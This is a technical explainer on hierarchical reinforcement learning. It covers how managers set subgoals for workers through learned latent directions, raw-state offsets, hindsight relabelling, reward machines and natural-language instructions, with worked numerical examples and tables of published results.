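Raw readings work poorly as goals when they form an image, because the manager would have to produce a whole target image. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns a more compact space for its goals. One network turns the screen of a video game into a list of numbers $s_t$, called the latent state. The manager then outputs a direction $g_t$ in the space of these lists, and the worker presses the buttons.

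The worker earns a reward for moving the latent state in the directions it received over the last $c$ steps:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

The cosine is 1 if the latent state changes in exactly the direction the manager set, 0 if the change is at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it is opposite. If the goal is (1, 0) and the latent state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (30, 40) also gives 0.6, because only the direction counts. A worker can never complete such a goal, so the manager has to send a new direction in time.

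Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state than bring it to an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, they gave the worker one fixed goal for a whole episode and found that this goal made the submarine surface for air.

The manager learns from the direction in which the latent state moved. The update turns the manager's goal towards that direction if the game then went better than expected, and away from it if the game went worse. This does not require judging whether the worker followed the goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues also tried adjusting the goals with corrections passed back through the worker, which would make the goals internal signals with no meaning of their own. That version did clearly worse, as did one that used target points instead of directions.

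The worker maximises $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the return from the game, $R^I$ is the return from following goals, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, so it isn't subject to strict reward hiding. A worker trained on $R^I$ alone did worse than one trained on both.

The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many lethal traps and few rewards. The layered agent solved the first room within 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. An undivided recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for solving that room, and did not improve until about 900 million. Some of the learned goals corresponded to a ladder and a key, places that earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. Results on other games were mixed. The layered agent scored about seven times as much as the others on *Frostbite*, but less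 than the undivided network on *Alien*, *Seaquest* and *Breakout*.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also took agents that had been trained to repeat every button press four times, adjusted their time settings, and retrained them without the repetition. The retrained layered agents beat layered agents trained from scratch, as well as undivided agents, whether retrained or trained from scratch. The manager's directions concern changes in the game rather than buttons, so much of what it had learned still applied when the worker's controls changed.

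### When the code changes its meaning

When a subgoal is given in a learned space, the same subgoal can later refer to a different state, because the network that turns observations into latent states is still changing. This doesn't happen with the coordinates of a spot on the table, which always refer to the same spot.

Suppose the code for the fork is a single number, and early in training the network computes it as 0.1 times the distance from the plate in centimetres. The subgoal 0.5 then stands for a fork 5 cm from the plate. After several thousand updates, the network multiplies by 0.2 instead, and 0.5 stands for 2.5 cm. If the worker still puts the fork at 5 cm, its reward under the negative-distance rule falls from 0, the best possible, to −0.5. The manager's past experience is also out of date, because sending 0.5 will no longer lead to the same result.

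*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) also finds that stable codes help keep the worker's rewards and the outcomes of the manager's choices from shifting. Its method learns a range of possible mappings from states to codes instead of just one.

FeUdal Networks learn only from recent experience, so few of the rewards they use come from an outdated version of the latent representation. They also treat the latent states as fixed when they update the manager's goals, which Vezhnevets and colleagues say avoids trivial solutions. Otherwise, the program could presumably make goals and movements match better by changing how it represents states, without choosing better directions.

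HIRO avoids the drift because its subgoals are changes in the raw readings. Given the subgoal $g_t$ in state $s_t$, the worker should reach the state $s_t + g_t$. After each step, a fixed rule subtracts the change already made from the subgoal. A subgoal to move the fork 30 cm to the left becomes a subgoal to move it 12 cm once it has moved 18 cm.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged "ant". In Ant Gather, it gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point for each bomb it hits. In Ant Maze, it walks through a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it must move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and use it to cross. They then replaced parts of HIRO with parts of FeUdal Networks. The table gives the points in Ant Gather and the success rates in the other tasks, averaged over ten runs.

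| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With the cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With all FeUdal changes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nachum and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, when raw states give the worker a meaningful reward even before it can reach any subgoal and before the task has given any reward. But the comparison somewhat favours HIRO. The official FeUdal code was not available, so they rebuilt its main ideas inside their own program. The ant also receives a short, complete list of readings, whereas the original FeUdal agent had to interpret screen images.

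Later researchers looked for learned spaces with a firmer basis. *HIQL* (2023), which learns from a fixed dataset, takes its code from a value network that estimates how good a state is for reaching a given goal. The network first compresses the goal $g$ to a code $\phi(g)$, and the manager sends the worker subgoals encoded in the same way. In a deterministic environment, if $\phi(g)$ is enough to compute the correct values, it is also enough to choose the best actions.

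### How a manager learns while its worker is changing

Even with a fixed code, the manager's stored experience can become misleading as the worker learns. Suppose the manager orders a 20 cm move to the left, but the worker can't yet control the arm well and moves the fork only 5 cm. The manager stores this experience and learns from it again later. By then, the worker may be able to move the fork the full 20 cm, so the stored result would be out of date.

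Dayan and Hinton let a manager learn only from orders that the levels below had obeyed, and FeUdal Networks discard old experience. Both approaches waste data, which is expensive to collect on a real robot. Three later methods are designed to keep more of it.

HIRO rewrites the order in the record. It asks which subgoal would make today's worker do what the old worker did. In the example, that is probably "5 cm to the left". The program compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate $\tilde g$ it computes the score

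$$-\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} \left\| a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \right\|^2$$

where $a_i$ is the action in the record, $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action today's worker would choose in the same state, and $\tilde g_i$ is what remains of the candidate subgoal at that step. The candidate with the highest score replaces the original order.

To do this, the manager's learning program needs every state and action from the attempt, as well as the worker's current policy. That is far more than the feudal scheme allowed a manager to see. But HIRO doesn't need to check whether the worker met its subgoal.

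The correction clearly helped in Ant Push and Ant Fall, though the system did quite well on the easier tasks without it. In Ant Gather, training the worker first and then freezing it worked better than correcting the records, which suggested to Nachum and colleagues that the correction is imperfect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) attributes this partly to the current worker not repeating the old actions exactly, even when given the best candidate subgoal. After the first small deviation, the worker may never visit the next state in the record, and the errors accumulate.

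Hierarchical Actor-Critic, from *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017), uses a simpler method, replacing the subgoal in the manager's record with the state the worker actually reached. If the manager set A as the subgoal and the worker reached B, the record lists B as both the subgoal and the result. The manager therefore trains as if its worker were already perfect, and its records stay valid while the worker improves. The worker has to report only the state it reached.

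Each level has at most $H$ steps to reach its goal and uses the threshold reward. Each level also stores copies of its attempts with the goals changed, as in hindsight experience replay, so that every copy contains some successes.

These records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager gets no information about subgoals that are too far away, and its network may assign them high values by accident. A manager whose worker is limited to five steps might then set a subgoal on the far side of the room.

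Levy and colleagues close the gap with *subgoal testing*. In a fraction of cases, the levels below have to follow their current policies without the random variations they normally use for exploration. If the worker misses the subgoal in such a test, the manager gets a penalty of $-H$, here −5. Penalising every miss, including those during exploration, worked worse, probably because a worker trying random movements may miss a subgoal it could easily have reached.

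The report therefore consists of the final state and, after a test, a verdict, and the two can conflict. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), another paper on the method, acknowledges that a manager may find a subgoal useful in one episode because the worker happened to reach it, then receive a penalty for the same subgoal in another. If nine records give a value of −3 and one gives a penalty of −5, the estimate settles near −3.2. Because tests are rare compared with ordinary records, the penalties shift the manager only slightly towards subgoals its worker can already reach.

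In Levy and colleagues' experiments, agents with three levels beat agents with two on every task, and agents with two levels beat agents with one. A revised version of the paper reports that the two-level system clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. These tasks gave only sparse rewards, which hindsight handles particularly well, so the result does not contradict HIRO's success in the ant mazes.

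The third method sends the worker's difficulty upward. Kreidieh, Parajuli and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare a manager and worker with separate rewards to two players in a game whose interests may conflict. Their method, HRL-CG, also known as CHER, adds the worker's expected reward to the manager's objective:

$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w$$

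Here $\eta_m$ is the manager's expected return from the task, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected return from its subgoals, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose an ambitious subgoal gives the manager an expected return of 10 but gives the worker −40, because the fork stays far from its target for a long time. A more modest subgoal gives them 9 and −10. The manager prefers the ambitious subgoal when $\lambda = 0$, but prefers the modest one when $\lambda = 0.1$, because the totals are then 6 and 8.

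The manager's network learns from a gradient, which indicates how the worker's expected reward would change if the subgoal moved slightly in any direction. This tells the manager more than a verdict would, since it also shows which nearby subgoal would be easier. To compute the gradient, the manager and worker must both be networks in the same training program. Kreidieh and colleagues report better results than existing methods on a set of long tasks.

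If the weight $\lambda$ on the worker's score is too large, the manager will choose subgoals that are easy and useless. For example, suppose an order to leave the fork where it is gives both parts a score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, that order beats the other two subgoals, which now total −30 and −1.

### Walls and impossible orders

All these rewards can mislead the worker when the straight line to the subgoal is blocked. Suppose the fork is 10 cm from its place, with a long tray in between. Going around the tray takes five moves, which leave the fork 14, 18, 16, 8 and 0 cm from its place. Under the negative-distance reward, this detour earns a total of −56, while pushing against the tray for five moves earns −50. If the manager replaces the subgoal every five moves, the worker earns the most reward by never going around.

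The detour earns a higher total under the other two rewards, 10 against 0 for the progress reward and −4 against −5 for the threshold reward. But the worker may not find it, because the threshold reward doesn't guide the worker towards the detour and the progress reward penalises its first two moves.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes a repair called G4RL that uses the agent's own travels as a map. The program keeps a graph of visited states and counts how often the agent moves directly between each pair. A network then learns a code for each state such that the product of two codes is high when the agent often passes between the two states. The worker's reward is

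$$r = -\left\| \phi(s_{t+1}) - g_t \right\|^2 + \alpha_l\, E(\phi(s_{t+1}))^{\top} E(g_t)$$

where $\phi$ gives the ordinary description of the state, $E$ gives the learned code and $\alpha_l$ is a weight. Two spots on opposite sides of a tray are close by the first term but get little from the second. The manager receives a similar bonus for subgoals that are well connected to the present state, which discourages orders the worker can't carry out.

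According to Zhang, the addition significantly improved both HIRO and HRAC, another method with a distance reward, in the ant maze, a sparse-reward version of it, and Ant Gather. It roughly doubled the training time. The graph also relies on the agent being able to go back the way it came, which is impossible once a block has fallen into a chasm, though Zhang reports gains in some tasks of that kind too. Because the network trains only on direct moves between states, it probably distinguishes adjacent states from non-adjacent ones better than it distinguishes short detours from long ones.

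Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) still use plain distance in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. In a search-and-rescue task, they reward the worker with the negative distance between the subgoal and selected features of the state. They report that the layered agent had a higher success rate and covered the search area better than an undivided agent. That comparison supports the use of layers, but it is not evidence that this reward works better than the alternatives.

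A manager that can output any list of readings may set a subgoal that no worker can reach, such as a fork inside a plate or an ant whose legs pass through the floor. Under a distance reward, the worker will get as close as it can and still collect a penalty at every step. HIRO's manager learns to avoid such subgoals only through their effect on the task, whereas Hierarchical Actor-Critic penalises them directly through subgoal testing.

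### What a poor goal space can cost

A subgoal can specify only what its code can express. If the fork's code contains its position but not its angle, the manager can't specify that the handle should point towards the diner, however good the worker is.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. They compare the best manager that has to use the given code with an ideal manager that can trigger any behaviour directly. Consider the simple case in which the manager sends a new subgoal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action there is a subgoal that makes the worker produce nearly the same next state, so that the probability of any outcome differs by at most $\epsilon$. The loss in total reward is then at most

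$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R_{\max}\, \epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, positive or negative, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the formula limits the loss from an error of $\epsilon = 0.01$ to 198. Total rewards range from −100 to 100, so the loss could never exceed 200 anyway, and the formula rules out almost nothing. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the error has to be below about 0.0005. With $\gamma = 0.9$, total rewards range from −10 to 10, and the loss from an error of 0.01 is at most 1.8.

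If the manager chooses a subgoal only every $c$ steps, one factor of $1-\gamma$ in the denominator becomes $1-\gamma^c$. For $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit falls from 198 to about 21. But the code must then be able to trigger nearly every possible ten-step behaviour, which is much harder to achieve. Both limits are worst cases, not measured losses, and apply when the manager makes the best possible use of its code.

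If $\epsilon$ is 0, so is the loss, even when the code leaves out most of the state. The code only has to let the manager bring about every effect that the worker's actions could have. Nachum and colleagues therefore treat a subgoal as an identifier that the manager uses to activate a behaviour. Arbitrary codes such as "17" could satisfy the condition as well as coordinates could, provided there were enough of them to cover all the useful behaviours.

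The training method based on this theory uses two networks. One computes a code for each state, and the other predicts the code of a future state from the present state and the next few actions. Training moves the prediction closer to the code of the state that really follows and away from the codes of other states. The ant's learned code came close to its true position in the maze, even when that position was visible only in a small image from above. On all but the simplest tasks, this was the only learned code whose results came near those of a manager given the true coordinates.

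In a task where the ant had to push a block through the corridor, the learned code depended more on the block's position than on the ant's, although nobody had specified that the block mattered.

Some subgoals are hard to express as target states even when the code includes everything relevant. A target state is a single point, and the threshold adds the same tolerance in every direction. To request a fork anywhere to the left of the plate, with no glass in the way, the manager would have to send one such arrangement as the target, and the worker would lose reward for producing any of the others.

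## Subgoals given as formal conditions

If the goal is to have the fork anywhere to the left of the plate, with no glass in the way, the manager can send the worker that condition instead of a target state. A short program can check the condition from the positions of the three objects. Every arrangement that satisfies it counts as a success, so the worker loses no reward by choosing one of them over another.

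### When a skill stops and whether it succeeded

The options framework already has a condition of this kind, the rule for when a skill, or option, stops. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of an option for opening a door. It might start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and end when the door is open.

In that example, the option stops when it has succeeded, but options often stop without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot docking with its battery charger. The option ends when the robot has docked. It also ends when the charger is out of sight, because the policy covers only states in which the robot can see the charger. Some options should also stop after a time limit. A rule that depends only on the current state can't enforce that limit, so the option needs a record of what has happened since it began.

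To separate good endings from bad ones, Sutton and colleagues give each state $s$ in which the option can end a *subgoal value* $g(s)$. For a robot leaving a room, the hallway it should reach has the value 1, and the other hallway has the value 0. (MAXQ's pseudo-rewards do the same job.) The learning rule is ordinary Q-learning until the option ends. On the last step, the subgoal value takes the place of the estimate of future reward:

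$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, g(s') - Q_g(s,a)\,\big]$$

If every move succeeds, the other rewards are 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a square five steps from the right hallway has a value of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on eight such hallway options. The agent moved at random, without trying to reach any particular hallway, but the learned values still approached the correct ones for all eight. A program that stores the tests can score the same step against every subgoal, including ones that nobody had set at the time.

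*Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021) uses a single check for both stopping and success. Each subgoal is a *predicate*, a statement that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the agent has the red key". The worker's option ends exactly when the predicate becomes true, and the worker then receives a fixed bonus. The option has no rule for giving up, so if the key falls where the agent can't reach it, the predicate stays false and the worker continues until something else ends the run.

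In this design, the manager's reward for assigning a subtask depends on how often the worker completes it. Once the worker succeeds in more than 90% of its attempts, the manager receives the environment reward that the worker collects during the subtask. Below that rate, the manager gets a small penalty, which becomes much larger if the worker still fails after a set number of attempts. The manager therefore learns to avoid assigning subtasks that the worker can't complete. Xu and Fekri report that their system needs roughly 30% to 40% less data than earlier methods, but it also learns rules for predicting the effects of each subgoal, so the savings can't all be attributed to the shared check.

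### Reward machines

Suppose the order is "put the plate down, then put the fork to the left of it, and never drop anything". A picture of the finished table can't show whether the robot obeyed, because the table looks the same if the arm dropped the fork and picked it up again, so the test has to keep track of what happened along the way.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply one in the form of a small diagram of states and arrows. In its simple version, a *reward machine* has a limited number of states. It begins in one of them and stops when it reaches a final state. At each step it receives the set $\sigma$ of named events that have just occurred. Two fixed rules then turn its present state $u$ and these events into its next state $u'$ and a reward $r$:

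$$u' = \delta_u(u, \sigma), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, \sigma)$$ A separate *labelling function* looks at the agent's last step and determines which events occurred.

For the order above, three events are enough: *plate* (the arm has just set the plate down in its place), *fork* (the arm has just set the fork down to the left of the plate's place) and *drop* (something has fallen).

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
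|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *plate* without *drop* | Plate down | 0 |
| Start | *drop* | Failed | −1 |
| Plate down | *fork* without *drop* | Done | 1 |
| Plate down | *drop* | Failed | −1 |

With any other event, or none, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. Two runs then look like this:

| Step | Successful run | State | Reward | Failed run | State | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
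| 1 | Arm lifts plate | Start | 0 | Arm lifts plate | Start | 0 |
| 2 | Arm sets plate down | Plate down | 0 | Arm sets plate down | Plate down | 0 |
| 3 | Arm lifts fork | Plate down | 0 | Arm lifts fork | Plate down | 0 |
| 4 | Arm sets fork down on the left | Done | 1 | Fork slips and falls | Failed | −1 |

Failed is a final state, so picking the fork up again earns no reward. If the arm sets the fork down before the plate, the machine stays in Start and the reward is 0, although the same movement would have earned 1 if the plate had already been set down.

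The event *fork* means that the arm has just put the fork to the left. If it meant only that the fork is lying there, the robot could earn the full reward for the wrong order, putting the fork down first and the plate second. The machine would move to Plate down when the robot placed the plate, and at the next step it would move to Done because the fork was still lying there.

Because the reward depends on what happened earlier, the worker's policy needs both the machine state and the state of the table as inputs. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods such as Q-learning apply.

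Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide a reward function from the agent, since someone had to program the function anyway. In their main example, an agent on a grid must pick up coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. If it walks into the office without coffee, it earns nothing. But an agent that has the reward machine can calculate that the same step would have earned 1 if it had been carrying coffee, and can store that as an additional experience. It can then learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

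The machine can also provide guidance along the way. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, follow earlier work in giving each machine state $u$ a potential $\Phi(u)$, equal to the number of machine states minus the number of transitions still needed to reach success. A move from $u$ to $u'$ earns an additional reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

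In the table-laying machine, Start has a potential of 2, Plate down 3 and Done 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, setting down the plate adds 0.7 to the reward, while each step waiting in Start subtracts 0.2. Adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policies are best, so the robot gets early credit for the plate without learning to stop there.

In the general version of a reward machine, each state can have its own complete reward function. The robot could earn a distance reward for the plate while the machine is in Start, and a distance reward for the fork after that. This combines a formal order of steps with the graded rewards for target states.

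A machine with a fixed number of states can't count without limit, so it can't check that there are as many forks as guests if any number of guests may come. If at most twelve guests may come, a designer can add enough states to keep count, but the machine grows quickly.

Within these limits, the planner, the arm controller and a separate judge will reach the same final state, and so the same verdict, if they have the same machine and the same list of events. The controller can therefore report the events, or just the machine's present state, and the planner can check the result. The parts have to share the machine and the names of the events, but their internal models of forks can be entirely different.

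### Machines that call other machines

A single reward machine for setting a table for twelve would be large because it would repeat the same few steps for every guest. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one machine call another instead. The machine for the dinner calls the machine for one place setting, which calls the machines for the plate and the fork. When a called machine reaches its accepting state, which marks success, control returns to the caller, which moves to its next state. A machine may not call itself, directly or through others.

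Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that when a hierarchy of machines is flattened into a single machine, the number of states and transitions can grow exponentially with the number of levels. For example, suppose each machine consists of two steps, and each step calls the machine one level below. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 20 transitions in total, while a single machine for the same task would need $2^{10} = 1024$.

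Each level has its own exact test and its own reward. At the bottom, a worker earns 1 when it brings about a particular combination of events and 0 otherwise. Higher up, the policy that directs a machine earns 1 when that machine reaches its accepting state. Rewards are local, so setting a place at the table can count as a success even if the dinner later fails. As in Dayan and Hinton's maze, the upper levels learn only from orders that the levels below completed. Training is meant to produce recursively optimal policies, as in MAXQ, so a worker with an exact test for "leave the room" can still choose a door that is wrong for the larger task.

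If any machine in the hierarchy reaches a rejecting state, which marks a failure that can't be undone, the whole task fails. This suits a rule like "never drop anything", but it is too strict for a mistake that the manager could correct by giving the order again.

The machines respond to events, whichever skill the agent has chosen. In one task, the agent makes a book from paper and leather, which it can prepare in either order. If it starts making paper but finds the first ingredient for leather, the leather machine starts and the agent stops using the skill for making paper.

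Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested the method mainly in CraftWorld, a set of small grids in which an agent collects materials and makes things from them. A logic program found the smallest machine that fitted the recorded events of successful, failed and unfinished runs, so the agent didn't need to be given the machines in advance. The method started with simple tasks and reused their machines in harder ones. Learning the machines for all 13 tasks took 17 to 27 minutes of computing time on average, depending on the type of grid.

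The machine for fetching a bucket of milk, which calls the machine for making a bucket, took 1.5 seconds to learn. The same program took 3.2 seconds to learn a flat machine for this task, and three other programs took 17, 326 and 348 seconds. The comparison slightly favors the hierarchy, because the 1.5 seconds presumably don't include learning the bucket machine. The difference is much clearer for the book and two harder tasks, where the hierarchies took a few minutes at most to learn and none of the programs could learn a useful flat machine within the two-hour limit.

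The skills learned on simple tasks also helped the agent find its first successes on harder ones. In a grid of four rooms, each with lava, an agent that used only single moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect enough successful runs of the milk task as an agent that could try its existing skills. Skills helped much less in an open grid without lava, since the agent found most materials by chance anyway.

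When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wrote the machines by hand and compared only how fast the agent learned to act, the hierarchy made little difference on the milk task but sped up learning on the two hardest tasks they show. In CraftWorld, the program learned five to seven times faster when it could call only the machines that a task needed, so the search is likely to slow down as an agent learns more skills and its library of machines grows.

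### From observations to events

These tests are exact only after something has turned raw observations into named events. On a grid this is easy, because each event corresponds to a square. Xu and Fekri's agent receives the truth values of its predicates directly from the environment. A robot at a real table needs a detector that can tell from camera images and pressure readings when the arm has set a fork to the left of the plate. Designers often train such a detector from examples, and it can be wrong.

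If the arm sets down a knife and the detector reports *fork*, the machine moves to Done and the worker gets a reward of 1 for placing the wrong item. A missed event can also make later rewards wrong. If the detector misses the plate at step 2, the machine is still in Start when the arm sets the fork down correctly at step 4, so the worker gets 0 even though the fork was detected correctly.

A "never" condition is especially sensitive to false alarms because a single one fails the run. Suppose the *drop* detector gives a false alarm in 1% of steps, independently at each step. In a 200-step run with no drops, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$. Keeping this probability below 5% requires a false alarm rate of at most about one in 3,900 steps.

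Rare events make even accurate detectors unreliable. Parac and colleagues use the coffee task, in which two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. Their sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and correctly reports its absence 99% of the time when it isn't. If the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has really found coffee is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

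For the office, which is only one square, the same formula gives 0.48, so more than half of the sensor's alarms would be false.

Their method therefore keeps a probability for every state the machine could be in. After the coffee sensor fires, the machine has collected the coffee with probability 0.65 and is still in its first state with probability 0.35. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure:

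$$r = \big[b_{t+1}(\text{done}) - b_t(\text{done})\big] - \big[b_{t+1}(\text{failed}) - b_t(\text{failed})\big]$$

where $b_t(u)$ is the probability at time $t$ that the machine is in state $u$. Suppose the plate is down with probability 0.9, and the detector's output makes it 80% likely that the arm has just set the fork down correctly. The probability of Done rises from 0 to 0.72, so the worker earns 0.72.

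This protects the worker from most false alarms, but it can also make the penalty for real failures very small. Suppose the arm drops something in one step out of 10,000, and the detector is right 99% of the time both when something drops and when nothing does. Only about 1% of alarms are then real, so the worker loses about 0.01 for each alarm, even a real one. A better formula can't fix this, because the missing information has to come from a better detector or a second one, such as a microphone.

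The agent also has to learn the machine from these uncertain records. Parac and colleagues sample several definite versions of each record, including each event with its estimated probability, and give more weight to versions that come up often. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that gets the heavily weighted examples right. Because the program can ignore odd examples as noise, it might also ignore a rare but genuine one. To reduce this risk, Parac and colleagues add examples generated from the machine the agent is already using.

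To notice that a machine is wrong, the program needs information that doesn't come from the detectors. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is supervising. The program compares the actual outcome with the machine's probabilities. If the run succeeded, the error is $-\ln b(\text{done})$, which is 0.33 when the machine gave success a probability of 0.72, and 3.0 when it gave it 0.05. If the average error over several runs is too high, the program learns a new machine.

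In grid worlds and continuous-state environments, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember past events. So noisy detectors don't rule out learned machines. But the example calculations assume fixed, known error rates, and a worker that learns by trial and error may change them. If one way of holding a knife regularly triggers the *fork* detector, the worker will have a reason to hold knives that way, and false alarms will rise above the measured rate.

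A designer can also ask a language model to write the machine, or ordinary reward code, from a description in words. This saves work, but the result may be an exact test of the wrong condition. If the code gives a reward of 1 every time the arm sets the fork down to the left of the plate, a worker can collect the reward repeatedly by lifting the fork and putting it back. If the code gives 1 for the plate, 1 for the fork and −1 for each drop, the rule "never drop anything" becomes a penalty that other rewards can offset, and a run that places both items but has one drop still earns 1 in total.

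The logic programs check a machine against recorded runs whose outcomes are known, and the same check works for a machine written by a language model. Successful runs must end in an accepting state, failed runs in a rejecting state, and unfinished runs in neither. If the model left out drops that happen before the plate is down, the check will reveal the mistake only if a recorded run contains such a drop.

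## Subgoals given in ordinary language

A formal condition can use only the events and predicates that a designer has defined. A manager that sends sentences, such as "put the fork to the left of the plate", can combine familiar words into orders that nobody defined in advance. With names for 20 objects and 5 relations such as "left of" and "behind", it can give 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 orders of this form. If each order were an arbitrary code, like the number 17 earlier, the worker would have to learn all 1,900 separately. If it learns what "fork", "plate" and "left of" each mean, it may be able to follow orders it has never received.

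A sentence also leaves out whatever the manager doesn't care about. The order about the fork doesn't mention the napkin or the exact distance from the plate, so, like a formal condition, it covers a region of states. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) call language a "lossy channel" in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, because a description of what an agent did discards most of the visual detail. They consider this loss useful, since human language can still express nearly all the goals that matter to people.

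People can also read and write these messages. Stanford's CS 224R course describes a robot that an operator can correct in words while it works, for example to stop it pouring outside a bag. The operator's sentence replaces the manager's, and programmers can later train the manager on such corrections without changing the worker.

### A sentence contains no distance

When the subgoal was a position, the worker's reward came from comparing two lists of numbers. A sentence and a camera image can't be compared this way. Comparing two sentences doesn't help much either. "Put the fork to the left of the plate" and "put the fork to the right of the plate" differ by one word but ask for opposite results, while "put the plate to the right of the fork" describes the same arrangement as the first sentence.

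Something outside the sentence therefore has to connect it to states. A program can check whether the sentence is true of the table, or people can demonstrate what they do when they receive it. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) used a program in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Ahuja and colleagues used demonstrations. Both groups worked in small simulated worlds, and their agents are now of historical interest, but both ways of giving a sentence its meaning remain.

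### Instructions that a program can check

Jiang and colleagues' simulated table holds up to five objects, and the agent pushes one object at a time in one of eight directions. Each instruction is a question, such as whether there is a matte cyan sphere to the right of a red ball, and the worker has to push objects until the answer is yes.

Each question comes with a short program that looks up the answer in a list of neighbouring objects. Jiang and colleagues define one object as being to the right of another if it lies within a maximum distance and within a maximum angle of the exact direction. The worker had to learn this numerical definition from the program's outputs.

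Let $\Psi(s,g)$ be 1 if instruction $g$ holds in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The worker's reward for the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Psi(s_t,g) = 0 \text{ and } \Psi(s_{t+1},g) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The worker earns no reward for an order that is already satisfied, so it has to bring about the change itself. Unlike a reward machine, this test uses only the states before and after a single step, so it can't check an order like "never drop anything".

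A worker rarely earns this reward early in training. When goals are target states, a program can replace the goal of a failed attempt with the state the worker reached. Jiang and colleagues do the same with sentences. Suppose the instruction is to put the fork to the left of the plate, but the arm pushes it behind the plate. The statement "the fork is behind the plate" was false before the push and true after it, so the program stores a copy of the push with that statement as the instruction and a reward of 1. If one push makes several statements true, the program can store a successful copy for each.

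The program can also label a move with an instruction that the agent fulfilled later, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step in between. A move three steps before the success gets a reward of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Jiang and colleagues found this relabelling critical for good performance.

They expanded 600 instructions to more than 10,000 using synonyms and paraphrases. To test whether the words themselves helped, they compared sentences with other encodings of the same instructions and counted how many instructions the worker completed in 100 steps.

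Arbitrary codes worked at least as well as sentences when there were few codes. When each instruction had up to 20 different codes, much as an instruction in words can have many paraphrases, the worker that received codes did much worse, although the number of distinct jobs was still 600. The worker that received sentences improved as the number of sentences grew.

Another worker received only the number of times each word appeared in an instruction. It learned faster at first but stopped improving at about eight instructions per episode. Word counts can't distinguish "the red ball is left of the blue ball" from "the blue ball is left of the red ball".

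The most informative comparison used a network that compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which a second network could recover every word. Jiang and colleagues trained workers on part of the instructions and tested them on the rest. They first split the instructions at random. In a second split, they held out every instruction with "red" in its first half, so the word could appear only in the second half of a training instruction. The table gives the average number of instructions completed.

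| Instructions | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Compressed sentences | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

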